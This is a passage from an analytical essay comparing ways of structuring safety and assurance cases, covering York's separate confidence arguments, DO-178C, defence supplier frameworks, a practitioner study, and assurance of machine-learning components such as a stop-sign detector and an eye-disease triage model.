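McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, say explicitly that a good argument does not need a separate confidence argument. Both work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. Like the York researchers, they complain that safety cases become cluttered. Their first rule of thumb is to "use arguments for argumentation only", and they would put project plans, descriptions of work processes and details of analysis methods elsewhere.

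Their method borrows the idea of a contract from computer science. Each component guarantees something, provided that certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. Suppose the pump's software guarantees to stop each dose at the set amount, assuming that the motor stops within half a second of the command. The motor guarantees to stop within 0.3 seconds, assuming that the battery has enough charge. The safety case then has these modules:

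1. One shows that the software keeps its guarantee if the motor stops in time.
2. One shows that the motor keeps its guarantee if the battery has enough charge.
3. A short one shows that the motor's guarantee satisfies the software's assumption, because 0.3 seconds is less than half a second.

If the manufacturer changes the motor, the software module can stay as it is as long as its assumption does not change. Only the motor module needs to be redone, along with the short module if the stopping time is different.

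McGeorge and Glomsrud want each step of an argument to include an explicit justification. They reason that confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in the justification and in the premises, including the evidence for those premises. Justified confidence in all of these then "automatically implies" confidence in the conclusion, which "removes the need for a special 'confidence argument'".

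They present this as a lesson from practical experience and do not compare the two kinds of argument. The word "automatically" is also too strong, because slight doubts about many premises can add up, just as small deficits can.

A more basic problem is how to justify confidence in each premise. In their example, McGeorge and Glomsrud assume that competent experts have checked the analysis of the contracts, and that people can therefore trust it as evidence. A York author would put a claim point there, and a reviewer would ask who the experts were and what they checked. McGeorge and Glomsrud give good reasons for keeping these details out of the main argument, but somebody still has to write them down.

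Their contracts also need a check for completeness, which they leave to specialists in each field. If nobody realises that heat from the motor could spoil the insulin, no contract will mention it, and the pump could be dangerous even if every module is correct.

### One branch of the pump argument in integrated form

The branch on low blood sugar shows what the difference means for a reader. In the 2011 version, the step from the three delivery modes to this risk has two claim points, ACP.S2 on the inference and ACP.A5 on the list of modes. An author using the methods of Bloomfield and Rushby might write the branch like this:

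| Element | What the author writes | Where it goes in the York method |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of low blood sugar is adequately reduced | Safety argument |
| Justification | The pump affects blood sugar only through the insulin it delivers, so controlling excess insulin in every mode controls the risk | Confidence argument, at ACP.S2 |
| Three lower claims | Excess insulin is under control in the background supply, in larger doses and in priming | Safety argument |
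| Side-claim 1 | The pump has no other way of delivering insulin | Confidence argument, at ACP.A5 |
| Side-claim 2 | Insulin from different modes cannot add up to a harmful total | Confidence argument, at ACP.S2 |
| Defeater | A normal dose can be dangerous if the patient then misses a meal | A deficit at ACP.S2 |

The defeater is valid, so the author cannot rebut it. Until someone resolves it, the claim about low blood sugar and the top claim that the pump is adequately safe both count as unsupported. The designers might make the pump stop delivering insulin when blood sugar falls quickly. The author would then add a fourth lower claim, about normal doses without food, and correct the justification.

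Further down, the author reaches the software's test results. One claim states what the engineers measured, which is that the software never commanded more than the set dose in 5,000 tests. The useful claim above it is that the software never does so at all. The step between them needs side-claims that the tests covered the ways patients use the pump, that the testers used the version on sale, and that the table of expected doses did not come from the document the programmers used. The York method would put all of these side-claims in the confidence argument, at the claim point for the test results.

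For the part in the table, the integrated version has six claims, one justification and one defeater. The York version has four goals in the safety argument and, with the patterns applied in full, 13 in the confidence argument. The York version is larger partly because its patterns require the author to claim to have looked for deficits in the inference and in the list of modes. An integrated branch without defeaters, like a level without challenges in Hawkins's 2025 method, does not show whether the author looked for any.

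Different readers would prefer different versions. A doctor who wants to know how the pump prevents overdoses can read the four York goals without reading about test tables. An assessor who has to decide whether the three modes are enough would find the integrated version more useful, because it puts the conditions next to the step. In the York version, the assessor sees a black rectangle marking the claim point and has to look for the reasons in another diagram. If the author left out the claim point, nothing on the page shows that the step might be in doubt.

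Near the evidence, the integrated branch starts to resemble the mixed argument that Hawkins and colleagues criticized, with a claim about a table close to claims about overdoses. It should not grow in the same way, though, because every side-claim must state a condition that its step needs. This requirement excludes general reassurance about the company, as a claim point does.

### Which differences are only layout

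Both sides want authors to give reasons for believing their evidence, and to attach each reason to the item it concerns. Putting the reason in a box beside the evidence or in a diagram with a reference is a choice of layout, which software can leave to the reader. Bloomfield and Rushby's prototype can already hide or reveal defeaters, and a similar program could hide the side-claims from the doctor and show them to the assessor.

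The integrated methods also reintroduce separate parts where they help. For a statistically tested system, Bloomfield and Rushby put two branches under one claim. One derives the system's reliability from the tests. The other justifies relying on the tests, on the grounds that the oracle and procedure were sound and the testers used the right software. This second branch is very close to a confidence argument.

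They also want the assessor to write a separate "sentencing statement" at the end, giving a verdict on the system and explaining why the verdict is sound, including what evidence could have disproved the case. The statement differs from a York confidence argument mainly because the assessor writes it, and the assessor has less reason than the developer to be generous.

The substantive difference between Assurance 2.0 and the York method is how they handle missing support. In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater or a side-claim without evidence removes support from every claim above it, up to the claim that the pump is safe. In the York method, the safety argument looks the same whether the confidence argument is strong, weak or unfinished. A reviewer must read both and work out how a weakness in one affects the other, and a manager who sees only the safety argument could think the work is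 complete.

The York method has an advantage for doubts that are a matter of degree. A missing delivery mode invalidates the step, so it makes sense to treat "there are no other modes" as a premise. Slightly undertrained testers only make the results somewhat less convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby have to fit this weakness into a yes-or-no judgement of whether the evidence is strong enough, or record it as a residual doubt. In a York confidence argument, the author can explain how much it matters.

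An author can combine methods within one case. Conditions that the conclusion needs could go in the main argument as side-claims or goals, as Graydon did with the hazard list, and reasons for trusting the evidence could go in a separate confidence argument. This is close to what Rushby recommended in 2015. The pump case would then have considerably fewer than its current ten claim points, and the question of a fourth delivery mode would be in the safety argument, where a reviewer would see it.

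## What use in industry shows

In 2011 Hawkins and colleagues reported little from practice beyond their "preliminary experience" that separate arguments were clearer and the safety argument smaller. A company deciding whether to adopt the method would also want to know whether other companies use it, whether it makes safety cases easier to review, and whether it reveals faults that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The answers could easily differ, because engineers might use the method only when a customer requires it, and reviewers might find an argument easy to read even though it is wrong.

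### The argument behind DO-178C

DO-178C lists what developers of airliner software must achieve, but gives few reasons why achieving it makes the software safe enough. In September 2012 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, agreed to write out the standard's implicit argument as an assurance case. An assurance case is like a safety case, but may also argue for other properties, such as correctness. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) presents the result. Graydon is one of the four people behind the 2011 proposal, so this was not an independent trial of it.

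Their rules were to keep to the standard's own words, not to guess at reasons that the standard leaves out, and to finish writing the case before judging it. They took the idea of a separate confidence argument from the 2011 paper but left out its claim points. Each software level has a main argument and one confidence argument, joined by a single link.

At Level D, the least demanding, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The supporting claims are that the high-level requirements, which set out what the software must do, reflect what the system needs from it, and that the finished code meets those requirements. The confidence argument is about the developers' processes. Each higher level adds objectives to one or both arguments.

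| Level | Added to the main argument | Added to the confidence argument |
|---|---|---|
| D | Three objectives on the high-level requirements and five on the finished code | Planning, checks on the testing itself, version control, quality assurance, and liaison with the certification authority |
| C | Three more on the high-level requirements | Low-level requirements, software architecture and source code; more planning; tests that exercise every statement |
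| B | Three on suitability for the target computer and three on whether anyone can verify the developers' work | Independent checks for ten objectives; tests that exercise every decision |
| A | Nothing | Independent checks for more objectives; tests that show the effect of each condition |

Level C has 36 more objectives than Level D, but only three of them add a claim to the main argument. Most of the others concern the steps between the high-level requirements and the finished code. Developers have to write low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from directly, and then check them along with the architecture and the source code.

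Holloway and Graydon first put the low-level requirements in the main argument. After further thought they moved them to the confidence argument, and several DO-178C experts agreed. The move makes sense if the ultimate goal is for the finished code to meet the high-level requirements. Tests cannot cover every case, and the intermediate checks are a reason to believe that the code is also correct in untested cases.

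Level A, which applies to the most critical software, has the same main argument as Level B, so the two levels differ only in confidence. The claim about the software is the same at both levels, but Level A provides more reasons to believe it.

Those reasons are not secondary, though. In the earlier insulin pump example, the coverage tests at Levels C and B missed the programmer's mistake about low blood sugar, and the extra tests at Level A found it. In this case those extra tests belong to the confidence argument, so a fault that could hurt a patient might be found only there.

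### Two ways of sorting the same objectives

Holloway and Graydon write that DO-178C's objectives separate "rather cleanly" into main and confidence arguments, with a few exceptions. Rushby's work on the same standard suggests that the separation depends on who does it, even among people who know the standard well. He used only two of the seven objectives for high-level requirements as premises, while Holloway and Graydon put all seven in the main argument, so they agreed about only two.

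The York rule would give a third answer, because several of these objectives are about documents, for example that the requirements are consistent and traceable to the system requirements.

The boundary between the main argument and the confidence argument even differs between levels. The main argument for Level C does not mention low-level requirements, but the one for Level B adds an objective that they be verifiable. When the project team presented the case in public, one of the three most common questions was why the low-level requirements were in the confidence argument.

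None of these placements is plainly wrong, but reviewers cannot learn from one case where to look for a claim in the next.

### What the written-out case revealed

Three of the things that Holloway and Graydon noticed in the finished case would interest anybody who relies on DO-178C.

First, the standard leaves much to work done elsewhere. Its main argument equates safety with correctness, which is a mistake in general, because software can meet its requirements and still be dangerous. Equating the two is valid only if a separate safety process has already given the software every requirement it needs and assigned it the right level. The written case states this assumption, but Holloway and Graydon think the standard's own text hides it so well that some critics seem unaware of it. If the requirements are bad, developers who follow the standard will implement them correctly anyway, as happened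 with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

Holloway and Graydon also found a gap in the evidence. Every branch of the case ends in documents such as test results and trace data, which under the standard should be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable. But no objective requires developers to show that their requirements are complete or modifiable. Holloway and Graydon could only record the six qualities as an assumption, which they attached to the confidence argument at every level. They suggest that some assessors ask for proof of these qualities and others do not, which may be why the effort needed to gain approval reportedly varies.

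The third discovery was that DO-178C gives almost no reasons for its inferences. For Level D, the case needs a reason why compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability are enough to make the high-level requirements satisfactory. Holloway and Graydon could write only that showing these things "is sufficient for Level D software", which repeats the claim. The committee that wrote the standard tried to produce a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed about why, and they disagreed even more about why an objective applies at one level and not another.

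Two of these doubts concern inferences and one concerns the trustworthiness of evidence, which are the kinds of doubt that York's claim points are meant to mark. But the separation deserves only part of the credit, because a careful author would have had to state the same assumptions, and would have found the same reasons missing, in a single argument. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing the argument down at all. Writing it down also exposed a small contradiction in the standard, which requires stricter control of trace data in one table than in another.

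Holloway and Graydon do not judge whether the lower-level arguments are adequate. Whether three objectives are enough for the high-level requirements of a Level D system depends on what a project's documents contain, and their general case is not tied to a particular project. They suggest writing an assurance case for a realistic software product as a next step. The FAA instead took the work towards a small set of "overarching properties" that could become an alternative route to approval.

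### What the separation cost

The size of the case gives some idea of the work involved. Holloway and Graydon reprint a 2015 paper in which Holloway counts the parts of an earlier version. That version had 34 modules for Levels A to D, containing 131 goals, 42 strategies, 176 items of context and 161 references to evidence. Going by his breakdown by level, 12 modules belong to main arguments and 22 to confidence arguments.

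| Level | Modules in the main argument | Modules in the confidence argument |
|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| A | 1 | 3 |

The confidence arguments are therefore nearly twice as large as the main ones. This ratio is still much lower than in the pump example, where the York patterns would produce almost seven confidence claims for each safety goal. It is lower because each confidence argument covers a whole level instead of a single assertion.

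The saving makes the argument less specific. Version control is the reason to think that the testers tested the right build, but in this case it supports only a general claim that the evidence is adequate. York's claim points would show which reason applies to which item of evidence, but a reader of this case cannot tell. DO-178C does not make these connections, so Holloway and Graydon could not have added them without breaking their rule against guessing.

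Holloway also writes in the 2015 paper that reviewers of earlier versions commented favourably on the use of confidence arguments. This is encouraging, but they did not see a version with a single argument for comparison.

### Five principles for defence suppliers

In 2012 Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, put the split to a different use. A large military platform, such as a ship or an aircraft, contains software from many suppliers, and some of it is older than the project. The company that integrates the platform has to make one safety case out of whatever the suppliers deliver. Hawkins and Kelly list what goes wrong:

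- Suppliers differ about what counts as an acceptable approach to safety.
- Some provide too little evidence.
- Some do not know how their software could contribute to a hazard on the platform.
- Some say that their software is safe without showing it.

The integrator then has to do expensive extra work.

Their framework, which BAE Systems funded, tells suppliers what the integrator expects without telling them how to achieve it. It uses the two arguments to distinguish what every supplier must show from what depends on the risk. The risk argument, their name for the safety argument, always covers the same five principles, which the supplier has to demonstrate at every level of the design:

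- **Validity:** the safety requirements for the software deal properly with its contributions to hazards.
- **Satisfaction:** the software meets those requirements.
- **Decomposition:** the requirements keep their meaning as designers divide them into more detailed ones.
- **Hazardous behaviour:** the developers have looked for dangerous ways in which the software could fail and dealt with them.
- **Errors:** the developers have not introduced dangerous mistakes, such as a division by zero.

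The confidence argument varies. The integrator grades each contribution that the software makes to a hazard as critical, high, medium or low. The grade depends on how severe the outcome would be, how much control the software has, and whether other equipment provides a backup. It then determines how well the supplier must demonstrate each principle, and how rigorous the process behind the evidence must be. These are the criteria for satisfaction, with two of the five tests of trustworthiness:

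| Grade | How sure the supplier must be that the software meets its safety requirements | Who must be independent | Who may do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Absolutely sure, with no uncertainty | A separate organisation | An expert |
| High | The supplier has taken all reasonably practicable steps, and the remaining doubt is unlikely to lead to a violation | A separate department | A practitioner who needs no detailed supervision |
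| Medium | The remaining doubt would lead to a violation only in exceptional, defined circumstances | A separate department | A practitioner who needs no detailed supervision |
| Low | The remaining doubt could lead to a violation, but not in normal operation | A separate person | A supervised practitioner |

The other three tests of trustworthiness concern the method, the level of audit and the tools. For example, the supplier of critical software must give systematic reasons for believing that a verification tool works correctly, while for low-grade software there may be little or no evidence that it does.

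The framework is a practical answer to the complaint that goal-based standards leave contractors unsure what is required. Suppliers know the five principles from the start and can explain how work they have already done for IEC 61508 or DO-178B addresses each one. Where it does not, they have to plan how to produce the missing evidence. The framework also includes a statement of how much confidence is enough, which York's 2011 patterns lack.

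That statement is weakest at the top of the scale, because "absolute assurance" is not available for software of any size. Hawkins and Kelly make this clear in the same paper by listing the limits of tests, analyses and reviews. A supplier could combine several types of evidence and still not reach certainty. The wording for high-grade software, which asks for all reasonably practicable steps, is close to York's ACARP test and would probably be a better requirement for critical software too.

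The criteria also cover only four of the principles. They include no scale or list of evidence for validity, although requirements that miss a hazard would undermine the other four principles. The integrator may be better able than the supplier to judge validity, since it knows the platform's hazards, but then somebody has to hold the integrator to a standard as well.

Hawkins and Kelly write that the principles have held up on a number of platforms. For the framework as a whole, they say only that they believe it strikes the right balance between clarity and freedom for suppliers. Comparing how much extra work integrators did before and after adopting it could test this belief.

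### Shortfalls that surface after the contract

The criteria for the four grades build on earlier work by John McDermid and Derek Reinhardt, whose doctoral thesis at York is about military aircraft. Reinhardt's *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems* (2013) reviewed past projects of the Australian Defence Force. He found evidence that weaknesses in the usual approaches to assurance had contributed to delays and to the customer having to retain risks. The difficulties arose particularly when people had to judge the risk from software design mistakes or from missing or deficient evidence.

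Missing safety evidence is awkward to discover late. Suppose an air force learns after signing a contract that the supplier of a flight control system never tested part of the code. If the contract does not cover the missing tests, the air force can pay for them and wait, or accept the aircraft with an unresolved doubt. Neither option makes the aircraft safer in the meantime. The Ministry of Defence was in much the same position with the Chinook Mark 3.

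Reinhardt's remedy has three sets of assurance levels. The first covers how well the system's architecture prevents or tolerates faults, the second what is known about the product's behaviour, and the third the evidence for that knowledge. He classes each limitation in the evidence as intolerable, constrained or tolerable, much as Menon and colleagues put assurance deficits into bands. He also gives a method for writing all this into contracts. The customer sets benchmarks for arguments and evidence in the tender, so bidders have to propose theirs before anyone signs.

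His tests of the approach included workshops, a questionnaire, a comparison with real aircraft architectures, and use as an aid to audits and contract evaluation on several projects. He could not apply the whole framework to an actual project, and concludes only that it "could help" to avoid the problems he had found.

He concludes that how well a standard works depends heavily on the incentives it creates, which matters for any method of handling assurance deficits. A separate confidence argument can show a customer where the evidence is weak, but a supplier on a fixed-price contract has a strong incentive to deliver it late. Separating the two arguments would therefore help most if the customer asked for an outline of the confidence argument with the bid.

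Standish (2020), in *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, used numbers to address the same problem for software whose developers had not followed the usual process. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory sponsored the research. He gave attributes to each item of evidence and captured judgements about them with fuzzy logic, which calculates with graded judgements instead of a plain yes or no. A program then searched for efficient combinations of evidence, and decision makers could also consider cost and time. He tried the framework on several defence case studies and concluded that diverse evidence can achieve compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach. Scores like these serve some of the purpose of a confidence argument, but a reviewer who doubts a score still needs a written explanation of the reasons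 behind it.

### How practitioners gain confidence

The researchers who used the split in these projects were mostly connected with York or the 2011 proposal. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), three researchers at the University of Victoria in Canada invited 29 people from their professional networks who work on real systems, and interviewed 19 of them. The interviewees had an average of 16 years' experience in systems assurance. Nine had worked on assurance cases for cars, six in defence, four each in aviation, rail, and mining or oil and gas, and three each in medical devices and nuclear power. Many had worked in more than one industry.

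The researchers asked what methods the participants had used to assess their confidence in a case, then counted the answers.

| Method | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters, or other ways of raising doubts | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Judging the people who did the work | 5 |
| Examining each step of the argument in turn | 5 |
| Separate confidence arguments | 3 |
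| Ratios, such as the number of defeaters to claims | 3 |

So some people outside the research groups write separate confidence arguments, but not many. Lack of a suitable notation is unlikely to be the main reason that more don't, since 15 of the 19 had used GSN, and version 3 of the GSN standard had included claim points since 2021.

The figure of three may be too low or too high. The researchers asked an open question instead of reading out a list, so some participants may have forgotten to mention a confidence argument they once wrote. But the category covers any supplementary argument about confidence, so some of the three may not have followed the York method. The sample may also over-represent users of other methods. Thirteen participants were in North America and only four in Britain, where the practice of separating the two arguments originated. Simon Diemert, who led the study,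 has published on defeaters, and his contacts may use them more than most engineers do.

The participants' complaints about confidence methods in general suggest why the split has not spread further. Thirteen mentioned the extra work, and one said that even asking reviewers to look at every step of a large GSN diagram could become labour-intensive. The study cites a published assurance case of about 500 nodes for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. Few managers would agree to a confidence argument for every link in a diagram of that size. Twelve participants mentioned inadequate guidance, and some complained that they would have to master the theory before they could use a method or explain it to others.

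Quantitative methods, such as the one by Ayoub and colleagues, were even less popular. Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of them, and only two had used one on a real system. Some participants argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers and regulators might trust it.

Seventeen practitioners said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, and 16 thought it should be mandatory or at least recommended. But they used the results mostly to communicate with managers and other stakeholders. Only six had used them in deciding whether to put a system into service, the decision that the confidence argument is meant to inform.

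### Problems that doubt uncovered

One participant in the study said that their organisation had written a safety case for every release of a product. When it began to look systematically for reasons to doubt the argument, it found about 25 problems that nobody had seen before. It could fix some at once, but about 12 were difficult.

The participant was describing defeaters, so the result does not show that a separate confidence argument would have found the same problems. It does support an idea behind both methods, that having to write down their doubts helps authors find problems they would miss if they only defended a claim. The participant did not say how many of the 25 were faults in the product and how many were faults in the argument, so some may not have been dangerous.

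Participants did not know when to stop looking for defeaters, and they disagreed about whether to leave resolved ones in the finished case. Leaving them in shows that somebody looked for problems, but it may invite criticism from readers who do not know the method. Both difficulties would apply equally to a list of assurance deficits. The GSN standard and SCSC's companion guidance now cover defeaters as well as claim points, so an author using GSN can use either or both.

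### How to find out

None of these projects isolates the effect of separating the arguments. Holloway and Graydon's reviewers saw only the separated version, Hawkins and Kelly changed many things at once, and the interviews rely on people's memories. A controlled trial could give better evidence without being very large.

To test whether separating the safety and confidence arguments helps reviewers, researchers could take the safety cases of two systems of similar size, such as an insulin pump and a railway signal, and plant 12 flaws in each. Some flaws would concern hazards, such as one that is missing. Others would concern evidence, such as tests of the wrong software version or expected results taken from the same document the programmers used. A few should be visible only to someone who reads both arguments, such as two deficits that each rely on the other's evidence. An editor would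 lay out each case both as a single argument and as separate ones, with the same content. Otherwise the separate version might do better only because its patterns had prompted the author to write more.

Each reviewer would assess one system in each layout, with the same time limit. Half would start with the single argument and half with the separate ones, and the researchers would vary which system came in which layout. They would count the planted flaws each reviewer found and the false alarms.

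Suppose reviewers find half of the flaws in a single argument and would find 65% in separate ones, and that individual ability varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If each reviewer saw only one layout, the trial would need about 60 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each reviewer saw both, differences in ability would largely cancel out and about 14 would be enough, provided that the split helps everybody to a similar degree. The Victoria researchers recruited 19 practitioners for interviews, so 14 is realistic, though a review takes much longer than an interview. To detect a smaller rise, from 50% to 55%, the trial would need well over 100 reviewers.

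A harder and probably more important question is whether the split helps authors find faults, as it did with the missed meal in the pump example. To test this, researchers would give teams of engineers the same design, with faults planted in it, and ask them to write a safety case. Some teams would write a single argument, some would write separate safety and confidence arguments, and some would write a single argument with defeaters. Every team would have to spend the same number of hours, because extra time alone might explain why some teams found more faults.

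Teams are expensive, so a company might begin with a log. Each time a confidence argument prompted a change, its author would record whether the change was to the system, the operating instructions or only the wording of the argument. Without a comparison group, the company could not show that it would have missed the same faults with a single argument. But if a hundred entries contained no change to a system, the company would have good reason to spend its money on something other than separate confidence arguments.

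## Assurance deficits in machine-learning safety cases

The insulin pump's engineers can write down what its software should do, and if a test fails they can look for the mistake in the code. The developers of a program that learns to recognise pedestrians from thousands of labelled photographs can do neither, because nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Instead, they choose a type of model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a computer adjusts the numbers until the outputs match the labels.

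Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that developers often use data in place of a specification. This works worst for dangerous events, which are rare and hardly appear in the data. It is also hard to know what to change when a model fails a test.

The main evidence in a machine-learning safety case is the model's score on a sample of data it has not seen, and that sample is always sparse. For a program that reads road signs, AMLAS counts 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. These make 16,856 combinations, without including other factors such as a dirty lens. Conditions can also change after release. A program that predicts deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care depends on which patients the hospital admits there, and admission rules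 vary with the number of free beds.

An engineer can test an untested path in the pump's code but cannot test every unsampled input to a learned model, so some of the assurance deficit will always remain.

### Where the York patterns put the claims

York's work on assurance cases for machine learning began with medicine. *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) described an assurance case for a system that diagnoses eye disease and refers patients. Picardi and Habli wanted a reusable pattern that would make the clinical context clear as well as report that the system matched or beat some performance measure. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) then gave patterns for learned components in general.

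AMLAS combines such patterns with a six-stage development process. In the first stage, engineers use the hazards of the whole system to work out what the learned component has to do. The next four stages contain most of the argument about the model itself, and the last covers installing the model in the real system.

| Stage | What the author claims | Main evidence | Where the claim goes |
|---|---|---|---|
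| Requirements | The measurable requirements for the model capture what the component has to do | Expert review, simulation | Safety argument |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough | Checks of the data against written data requirements | Confidence argument, at a claim point on the data |
| Learning | The type of model, its settings and the development process are suitable | Developers' own tests, a log of their decisions | Confidence argument, at a claim point on the model |
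| Verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw | Test results, sometimes mathematical proof | Safety argument |

The two assurance claim points are next to the claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements. This seems a good use of separate safety and confidence arguments, since a reader can follow how the car avoids pedestrians without first reading how the photographs were collected.

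AMLAS does not follow the 2011 rule strictly, though. Its verification pattern, which is part of the safety argument, includes the claim that verification was independent of development, even though that claim is about people and procedures. The data claim point also covers the verification data, whose adequacy the author has to justify again in the verification stage. A reviewer who doubts the test photographs therefore has two justifications to check.

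The guidance does not seem to have had a second version, but the same six people restated the method in a journal paper, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Its deployment stage is fuller and includes a log of assumptions about the hardware, the supporting software and the inputs the model will receive. The paper deals mainly with models trained on labelled examples and does not cover large language models.

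The 2025 paper accepts that the descriptions of the system and its environment may each need a confidence argument, but omits these arguments from the pattern to keep it clear. The omission is awkward because the environment is one of the hardest things to describe fully for a self-driving car. An author who fills in the pattern as printed could miss the need for a confidence argument about that description.

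Neither document has a register of assurance deficits. Under AMLAS, developers record compromises in data collection in one log, mismatches between the data and its requirements in the validation results, and model choices in another log, with further documents for verification and deployment. AMLAS calls for developers to justify these gaps, but it has nothing like the 2011 claims about how likely counter-evidence is and how sensitive the argument is to it. Checking whether two gaps share a cause means reading all the documents, so a project would benefit from copying every gap into one list.

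### From a stop sign to a number

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary self-driving car. A camera feeds pictures to an object detector, which draws a box around each road sign and names it. They derive three safety requirements for stop signs:

- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The chance that it reports a stop sign that does not exist is below 1% in each frame.
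- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A detector can score 95% overall and still have a serious failure. Suppose a test drive passes 20 signs and films each one in 50 frames. One detector misses two or three frames of every sign, which hardly matters because the car has many other chances to see it. Another detects 19 signs in every frame but never detects the twentieth, perhaps because a branch covers half of it. Both score 95% over the 1,000 frames. The phrase "any stop sign" suggests that a detector must reach 95% on each sign separately, but a test report that gives only the total would not show whether it did.

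The 1% limit on false detections per frame is less strict than it looks. At ten frames a second, a detector at that limit would report 360 nonexistent stop signs an hour. The requirement makes sense only if the rest of the car ignores signs that appear for a single frame, and the safety argument has to show that it does.

The developers then have to translate these requirements into something they can measure on images. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding signs, avoiding false detections and placing its boxes accurately. The model must score at least 0.90 in clear weather and in rain, fog, glare and the other listed conditions.

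Justifying the 0.90 requires showing that a detector which breaks the 1.2-metre requirement would also fail the score. Otherwise, a detector could pass with some signs in the wrong place. The proposal is to show the reverse, that boxes too inaccurate for the score also break the requirement. Even if the required link were shown, an average can hide a few bad cases among many good ones.

The data create further deficits. The imaginary team has pictures from Germany, taken with a different camera, for a car that will drive in Britain. They remove signs that do not exist on British roads, but this does not add any missing British signs. They regard the cameras as comparable. They have too few pictures of heavy rain and add artificial ones, so the argument also assumes that artificial rain affects the detector as real rain does.

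Mathematical proof is of limited help. It can show that no change to an image below a certain size will alter a network's answer, but AMLAS warns that people learn little about how a network will behave in the rain from knowing that it is safe against changes of less than 0.06 in the pixel values.

### Thirteen urgent patients

AMLAS reports a test of a system that sorts patients with eye disease into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. On the test cases, the model classed urgent patients as routine 13 times. One of the eight specialists who looked at the same cases did so 20 times, and AMLAS concludes that the model can be considered to outperform that specialist on this type of error.

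Whether the model's 13 errors show that it is better than the specialist, who made 20, depends on which patients each got wrong. If they were wrong about entirely different patients, two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time. If the model's 13 errors were all among the specialist's 20, equally accurate judges would produce such a result less than 2% of the time. An assessor therefore needs to know which cases each got wrong, as well as the totals.

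An author who cites the figure of 13 as evidence would also have to address deficits in its trustworthiness (whether it is free from flaws) and its appropriateness (whether it suits the claim). The table lists the likely deficits, with reasons from other systems to take them seriously.

| Kind of deficit | Doubt about the 13 | Reason to take it seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness: labels | Some of the 13 may be mistakes in the labels, and wrong labels may hide other mistakes by the model | In a study by Krause and colleagues, cited in AMLAS, one model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote |
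| Trustworthiness: leakage | The developers may have seen the test cases, or used them to choose the model | AMLAS requires verification data that the developers never see |
| Trustworthiness: version | The clinic may run a different copy of the model from the one tested | The computer in the stop-sign example needs a compressed model, which may perform worse |
| Appropriateness: data unlike the field | The clinic's patients or scanners may differ from those in the test | A model for predicting kidney failure learned from data in which 93.6% of patients were male |
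| Appropriateness: metric not tied to the hazard | A count of wrong categories does not show who came to harm | Sending an urgent patient for observation is worse than doing the same to a semi-urgent one |

Label errors are the machine-learning equivalent of the pump's faulty table of expected doses. If the same specialists labelled the training and test cases, the model may have learned their mistakes, and the test would then score those mistakes as correct.

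Leakage can happen even if nobody looks at the test cases. Suppose developers train 20 models that are each right 95% of the time, test them all on the same 500 cases and keep the one that scores highest. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, that model should score nearly 97%, although it is no better than the others. AMLAS addresses this by requiring separate verification data for the chosen model.

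The remedies also differ. Another panel of doctors could check the labels, and engineers could rerun the tests on the compressed model. Only data from the clinic would help with patients unlike those in the test. More data would not fix a metric that treats a one-day delay the same as a one-month delay.

### A contract with stated uncertainty

The list of doubts does not show how much they matter together. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, propose a way to calculate this. They treat the safety argument as a contract: for every input that satisfies certain assumptions, the model's output satisfies certain guarantees. In symbols,

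∀i ∈ I. A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where i is an input, A the assumptions, M the model and G the guarantees.

Their example is a car that drives itself on motorways and has to recognise signs for construction sites, so that it can hand control back to the driver. The argument has three parts:

- **Assumptions:** the camera works, and the weather is within the specified limits.
- **Sufficiency:** if the assumptions hold, the model recognises every construction sign.
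- **Resilience:** if they do not hold, something detects this and switches the function off.

In subjective logic, a method of calculating with incomplete evidence, each part gets an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. Given r successes and s failures, belief is r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is the rest. The model found 500 signs and missed ten, which gives a belief of 0.977, a disbelief of 0.020 and an uncertainty of 0.004.

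The sufficiency claim is false if taken literally, because the model missed ten signs. Herd and colleagues accept that some errors will always remain, so the question is how often the function meets its guarantee.

They have no data for the other two parts. They judge the assumptions "very likely true with high confidence", which a standard conversion turns into a belief of 0.874. For the resilience claim they assume complete ignorance, with an uncertainty of one. To get a single expected value from an opinion, they multiply the uncertainty by a base rate, normally a half, and add the result to the belief.

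| Part | Expected value | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 0.911 | 0.78 |
| Sufficiency | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Resilience | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| The function satisfies its safety requirements | 0.98 | 0.896 |

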